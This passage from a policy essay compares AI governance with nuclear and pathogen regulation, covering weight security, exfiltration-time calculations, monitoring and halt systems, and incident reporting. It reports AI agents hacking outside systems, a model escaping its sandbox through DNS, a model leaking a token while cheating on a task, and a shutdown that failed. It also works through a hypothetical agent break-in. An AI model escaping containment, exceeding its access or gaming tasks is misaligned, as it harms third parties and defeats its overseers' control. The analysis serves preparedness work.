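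Government evaluators could also grow too close to the people they work beside, as bank examiners sometimes have. Rotating them between companies and giving them the right to report directly to the regulator would help. But evaluators can only go to companies the regulator already knows about. To find a developer that has reported nothing, the regulator would still need records of chip sales and electricity use, and an inspector who can visit an unfamiliar data center.

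## Protecting the weights

An evaluator inside a company can follow a model from training to release, but loses track of it once someone outside has a copy. If a government then shut down the cluster that trained the model, the copy would keep working.

A copy also costs far less than the original. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

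RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, because the people responsible already had the files.

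### Limiting what can leave

The time it takes to copy a model over a network is the model's size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 1-terabyte model, with one trillion weights, is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, slower than most home connections, it takes about 93 days.

| What a thief copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
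|---|---|---|---|
| A small add-on to a model | 100 megabytes | Less than a tenth of a second | 13 minutes |
| A model with 10 billion weights | 10 gigabytes | 8 seconds | 22 hours |
| A model with 1 trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |

A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Such a limit would not protect a password or a private email, which fits in a single message. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had argued for such limits two years earlier in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If a simple device on the outgoing line enforces the limit, even an attacker who controls every computer behind the device can't exceed it.

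The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. A limit just high enough for that traffic would let a thief take the whole model in a day, but doing so would use the entire allowance and leave customers without answers, which someone would soon notice. A thief who used only 5 percent of the allowance would be harder to spot but would need 20 days.

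Compressing the answers before they leave allows a lower limit. The shortest time in which a thief could take the model is then:

T = (w × S) / (c × V)

Here T is in days, S is the size of the weights in terabytes, and V is how many terabytes of text customers need each day. c is the fraction of the text's size that remains after compression, and w is the fraction of the weights' size that remains if the thief compresses them.

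Rinberg and colleagues compressed text by having a small language model predict each next token. Tokens the model rates as likely take few bits to record, and a copy of the model at the receiving end turns the bits back into text. This reduced real chatbot conversations to about 18 percent of their original size, or about 9 percent with versions of the model specialized by topic. If S and V are both 1 terabyte and the thief doesn't compress the weights, at 9 percent the developer has about 10 days.

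They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected machines drafts an answer and a large model inside answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. If this always worked, it could extend the 10 days to about 250. But on the harder tests, it corrected only 7 to 38 percent of the problems the small model had got wrong.

A thief can also compress the weights. Rounding each weight from one byte to half a byte usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, and would cut the 10 days to 5. Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect small files. Many organizations adapt a public model by training an add-on, and only the add-on is secret. If a team sends out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief sending data at the same rate could take a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours.

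Insiders are a different problem because they can carry a drive out of the facility or use their authority to raise the limit. A rival may not need the weights if it learns the developer's training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a person can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation.

### The five security levels

The scale that developers and standards groups now use for the security of weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

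| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's estimates of which attackers could use which methods are rough averages of the experts' opinions. Like the distances in the reactor siting rules, RAND's security levels are based on judgment, but they give companies and governments a common way to describe how secure a developer is.

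In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which commits the company to protecting the weights against most attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data that the company called preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower these limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights before anyone noticed.

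In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic explains that an employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. The company planned for criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not for sophisticated insiders, employees working for a foreign state, or determined attacks by states themselves. This protection is close to RAND's level 3, though weaker against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but the recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels.

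The most demanding standard is still a draft. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what level 5 would require against a hypothetical attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that none has yet. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but that does not mean their companies endorse or meet it.

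Under the draft, the weights would stay in a "weight enclave" inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how much data could leave the enclave, and people would have to work there in pairs. The limit is useful only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers would otherwise need different controls.

Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer too big for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Training one model across several data centers, as Google has done, would be very hard under these rules because the sites must keep exchanging large updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible. One speculative alternative is to carry drives between the sites once a day.

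At this level the building matters again, as a bank vault does. The rules cover who and what can enter or leave, not the distance to nearby homes.

The draft leaves some large gaps. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they find that current commercial AI chips lack some of the protections level 5 needs. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but defer specific measures against it to later versions. That looks like a serious omission now that OpenAI's agents have taken full control of one of the company's research clusters.

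Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. They conclude that the field has yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that no single company can handle threats from states. Their proposals include a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights. Several team members work for companies that sell AI security, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

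Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST, the federal standards institute, published a concept paper on security controls for AI systems in August 2025 and was still collecting comments on an outline of one part of the controls in February 2026. NIST says the controls are voluntary.

### Guarding and accounting for uranium

The best nuclear comparison for these measures is Parts 73 and 74 of the NRC's rules, which cover protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Unlike the siting rules, they are meant to keep unauthorized people from getting the material. The duties increase with the danger, and the strictest apply to license holders with at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of plutonium.

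Part 73 requires such a license holder to have barriers and armed guards that could resist an assault, including one aided by an insider. Guards also search departing people and vehicles for hidden material, which serves the same purpose as a limit on outgoing data.

Part 74 requires the license holder to keep records and check them against what is actually there. The main test is the inventory difference:

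ID = BI + A − R − EI

BI is the inventory at the beginning of the period, A is what the plant adds, R is what it removes, and EI is what the staff measure at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90, but the staff measure 89.5, so half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Because measurements are never exact, the strictest rules call for an investigation only if the difference is more than 300 grams and also more than three times the standard error. If the standard error is 100 grams, both thresholds are 300 grams, so a difference of half a kilogram calls for an investigation.

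Taking inventory of a model's weights wouldn't reveal a theft, because the developer would still have its master copy after a thief copied it. Police who find all the uranium missing from an inventory can return it and close the case, but finding a stolen copy of a model doesn't show how many other copies exist.

The developer can, however, compare the amount of outgoing data with its records of customers' answers. If 1.02 terabytes go out in a day and the recorded answers add up to 1 terabyte, someone should investigate the other 20 gigabytes. This check would miss a thief who hid pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, so the draft level 5 standard also calls for monitoring to detect hidden data.

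Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, with the chips as the centrifuges, but they see no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Once weights are released, the hardest step is already done, and a person with moderate skill in machine learning can use the model.

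### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

Pathogens are in one respect more like model weights than uranium is, because a thief can take a tiny sample from a vial without leaving an obvious gap, then grow more. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls organisms such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register the agents it holds, the rooms where people work with them and everyone who has access, and the FBI screens each of those people. The laboratory must also keep inventories, get approval before transferring an agent and report any theft or loss.

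A similar program for AI could register the most dangerous models, the people with access to the weights, and the machines that store them. It would face the same difficulty with insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorized access to anthrax, mailed the spores that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Congress added the FBI screening after the attacks.

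The program sets no minimum distance between a laboratory and a city. Boston University has a laboratory of the highest biosafety level in the middle of Boston, and its sealed rooms and filtered air protect the neighbors. People who work with pathogens still need a suitable place to grow them, and samples can die, whereas a copied model needs only storage and chips.

### When the developer publishes the weights

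All these protections are for weights that the holder wants to keep private. Many developers publish their weights, and RAND points out that guarding any particular copy then has no value.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23, 2026, and put the weights on Hugging Face in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would rent for about $70 an hour at $2 per chip. The model can also run on Huawei's chips, so American export controls would not necessarily stop someone from using it.

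No site license can control what people do with those copies, so any safeguard in the model has to be there before its release. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent, while the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. Removing the material therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but it left the released model behind DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent.

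Someone with the weights could also train the missing material back in. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic says that further training can probably remove safeguards so easily that a model with public weights may be unable to pass Anthropic's tests for misuse. A developer can still test a model before publishing it, offer it through a monitored service first, or keep the most dangerous version private. Moonshot offered its model through its own services for about twelve days before releasing the weights, which left little time to look for problems.

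Open release also has benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. People with their own copy of a model can keep using it if a company stops offering it, and they can run it where their data must stay private. Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyze the attack on its systems. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

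The Māori and cassava examples are a good argument against guarding every set of weights like enriched uranium. They don't settle what to do with a model that is very good at breaking into computers, because a farmer doesn't need that kind of model on a phone. The Hugging Face example is harder to dismiss, since the defenders needed a model that could analyze real attacks.

Open models also limit how long closed ones are worth guarding. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models. A thief who took 93 days to copy a model at 1 megabit per second might therefore gain little over what could by then be downloaded for free. The gap is longer for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If a closed model's weights stay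 secure for those months, software companies can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.

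## Planning for an AI emergency without a zone

Officials near a reactor make as many decisions as they can in advance, because in a severe accident they may have less than an hour to act. An AI incident can also move fast, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Even without an emergency planning zone, a developer and its regulator could decide beforehand which alarms should trigger a stop, who can order it, and whom to call.

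### Detecting and grading an event

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that partly corresponds to a reactor's instruments and its table of emergency action levels. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which search the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much computation as the inference it monitors.

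OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who let the hacking test continue after the June alert would have needed evidence that the alarm was false.

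Staff can use an alert like this to decide when to stop a job, but not how much outside help to call. The four reactor emergency classes guide both the on-site response and the call for outside help. For AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort losses of control by how severe the harm is and how long it persists. A deviation does limited harm, a bounded loss of control does serious harm that people can eventually contain, and a strict loss of control is one they can't contain. These degrees are useful for policy, but an engineer responding to an alert can't yet know how long the harm will last. A usable table of emergency classes would have to start from events a monitor can detect, such as a connection to the internet, a command run on another company's computer, or a large outgoing file.

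### Telling the authorities

The main rules for AI developers allow between one and fifteen days for a report, compared with 15 minutes for a reactor:

| Rule | Event | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor rules | Any declared emergency | State and local officials | 15 minutes |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public safety authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
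| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
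| EU code of practice | Death | Same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it.

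Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. If the reporting rules had applied, a report would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 in Europe and August 4 in California.

California did not require a report. State officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the attack. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies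 with SB 53 and the EU law, covers released models and only some risks from internal ones.

Slow reports are still useful because regulators can look for patterns in them. Reactor owners have 60 days to send the NRC a written account of many less urgent events, and California's reports can serve the same purpose. Developers and members of the public file them confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the emergency office sends a summary to the Legislature and the governor. But reactor owners must also phone in urgent events quickly. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law, gives informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" as a reason for timely reporting, but a 15-day deadline is of little help when a risk is ongoing.

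Nuclear plants handle very short deadlines by making a brief first call and correcting it later. This addresses the usual objection to such deadlines, which is that early information is often wrong. The EU code follows a similar but slower sequence, with a first report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

For incidents below the legal thresholds, disclosure depends largely on the company. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Such a process can still be slow to inform victims. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities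 there did not learn of it until September.

### Stopping the source

On September 20, a research model that OpenAI was training on a search task got a message out of its supposedly sealed environment. The model had access to a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and found a way to pass questions through it to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

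When an OpenAI model escaped containment, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also decided to start a new run rather than resume training the escaped model.

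On November 18, OpenAI described its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three barriers around the training. A sandbox restricts what the model's code can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers so that staff can find the weaknesses first.

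On October 22, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had discovered several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The barriers were therefore still imperfect when OpenAI judged it safe to continue.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt that staff can use if the barriers fail. Every research job that runs a model needs permission from this system. When someone withdraws permission, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the computers briefly store the result of their last permission check, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. The halt acts on the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The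 models' output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Similarly, in many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core and release them if the power fails.

A halt of this kind applies to the job wherever it is running. It would work the same way on a cluster in Texas as on one in Norway, provided both belong to the system.

### What a halt cannot recall

The time a model has to do damage is the sum of three delays:

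T = detection time + decision time + halt time

Under OpenAI's August targets, raising the alert can take up to 30 minutes and deciding whether to halt can take another 30. The halt itself takes 35 seconds, so the total is up to about an hour, and a faster halt would save at most 35 seconds. In September, the alert, decision and halt together took nearly three hours. They would have taken less than 19 minutes if someone had ordered a halt when acknowledging the alert and it had worked within 35 seconds.

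Even 19 minutes is long enough to lose a 1-terabyte model over a fast connection. But if the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, only about 450 megabytes can leave in an hour, less than a two-thousandth of the model. The limit gives the developer time to complete the halt before much of the model leaves. The developer still needs the halt, because a slow leak could otherwise continue for months.

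Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Anyone who had copied the token could use it until someone canceled it. Agents can also leave ordinary programs running on other people's computers, and these may keep guessing passwords or deleting files after the model is stopped.

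Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. Halting a model that customers use would be a harder decision, because a hospital or a bank might depend on it. Even if the developer halted the model, copies of the weights on other companies' chips would not be affected.

### Finding the people at risk

Emergency planners can list the households in a reactor's zone before an accident, but after an AI incident someone has to trace the model's connections to work out who is at risk.

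The first people to call are the operators of systems the model reached, whose network addresses should be in the developer's logs. The developer can also trace any credentials the model used to whoever issued them. If the model altered software, everyone who installed that version is at risk, and the supplier may be the only one who knows who they are. The developer's own customers need a warning if the model leaked their data or they are using a model with the same fault. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

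The protective actions differ from sheltering and evacuation, but people can also decide on them in advance. A company can cancel stolen passwords, disconnect a machine, withdraw a software update or restore clean files from a backup. It has to know which of these it can do without shutting down something vital, and it needs someone on call outside working hours.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control. This division of work is sensible, since a developer can't replace another company's passwords. It also serves the interests of OpenAI, whose agents caused the incidents. A company that has just been attacked may reasonably expect the developer to pay for some of the cleanup.

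### Exercises and government plans

Governments have begun to practice for AI emergencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the U.S. agency for civilian cyber defense, held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies and other agencies in 2024, and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the agency to add AI to its incident response playbooks.

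RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as the National Security Council's most senior committee and recommend a U.S. government response to an acute crisis involving advanced AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments and developers should have ready before a model escapes control. It also recommends a stronger safety culture and systems with security built in from the start.

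China has gone further in its written policies. The government classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the resulting proposals, which would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models and would have to report more kinds of incidents. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. Scott Wiener, who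 wrote that bill and SB 53, calls the veto a mistake. The new proposals are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

California would address an order to a company, which could use a central halt to carry it out on chips in other states. The order might come too late, because the state would first have to learn of the emergency, and SB 53 normally allows companies 15 days to report it.

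Tabletop exercises are useful for finding out who believes they are in charge, but they would probably not have revealed that OpenAI's automatic shutdown was going to fail in September. To find that sort of fault, a developer has to trip the alarm on a real job, preferably without warning the people on duty, and time how long the output takes to stop. A regulator could evaluate these drills, as FEMA does with drills at reactor sites, and could also call the emergency contacts to check that they answer.

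### A worked example

Suppose a developer in California is training a model on linked clusters in Texas and Ohio. At 2:00 a.m. on a Sunday, an agent in the training run finds a flaw in the network controls and breaks into a payroll software company in Oregon.

The monitoring system pages the on-call engineer at 2:12. Under the developer's table, a command on an outsider's computer requires an immediate halt and outside notification within 15 minutes, so the engineer can act without waking an executive. The engineer confirms the alert at 2:15 and orders the halt at 2:17. The agent's output stops in both states before 2:18. The outgoing line carries at most 1 megabit per second, so no more than 135 megabytes have left, which is too little for a copy of the weights but more than enough for passwords.

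At 2:28 the developer calls the state's emergency office and the payroll company's security line. The logs show that the agent altered a software update. The payroll company withdraws the update and finds that 38 of its 300 customers have already installed it. It calls those 38 first, and they disconnect the affected machines and restore them from backups. One of them, a water utility in Maine, switches its pumps to manual control.

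The agent also left a small program on a rented server, and the program keeps trying stolen passwords after the halt because it doesn't use the model. It runs until 3:40, when the developer reaches the cloud company that owns the server.

The people who live next to the two clusters have no action to take. Under SB 53, the developer might not have to report any of this, because nobody died or was injured. Without the table and the contact list, the developer would have spent the first hour deciding whether the alert was serious and looking for a phone number in Oregon.

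### Planning for an accident nobody has defined

The example is easy to plan for because its course is known, but a skeptic could object that real AI accidents are not so predictable. Reactor planners in 1978 had estimates of the likelihood and size of different radioactive releases, and AI developers have nothing comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that making such safety arguments as rigorous as those for nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of ability.

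Much of the preparation for an AI emergency doesn't depend on the emergency's details. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that experts in counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemics already prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. They consider three different AI emergencies: a model that escapes human control, a foreign government that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In all three, it helps to have an official who can take a call at night, logs that the model can't alter, and people with the authority to act on incomplete evidence. The 1978 task force also planned without basing its plans on one specific accident.

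That is a good answer for incidents like the ones in July and September, but a government can't use it to decide how much preparation is enough. An evaluator can check whether a county has enough buses for the people within 10 miles of a reactor, but nobody knows how many organizations an AI incident might affect at once, so a developer with an impressive plan could still be overwhelmed.

The reply is weakest for the worst cases. Gruetzemacher (2026) considers cases where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stopping the model in the developer's own clusters may be useless by then, because it could be running elsewhere. Gruetzemacher therefore pairs response with resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the harm while people try to contain it. For example, a water utility that can run its pumps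 by hand already has some resilience to attacks on its computers, whether by people or by an AI system.
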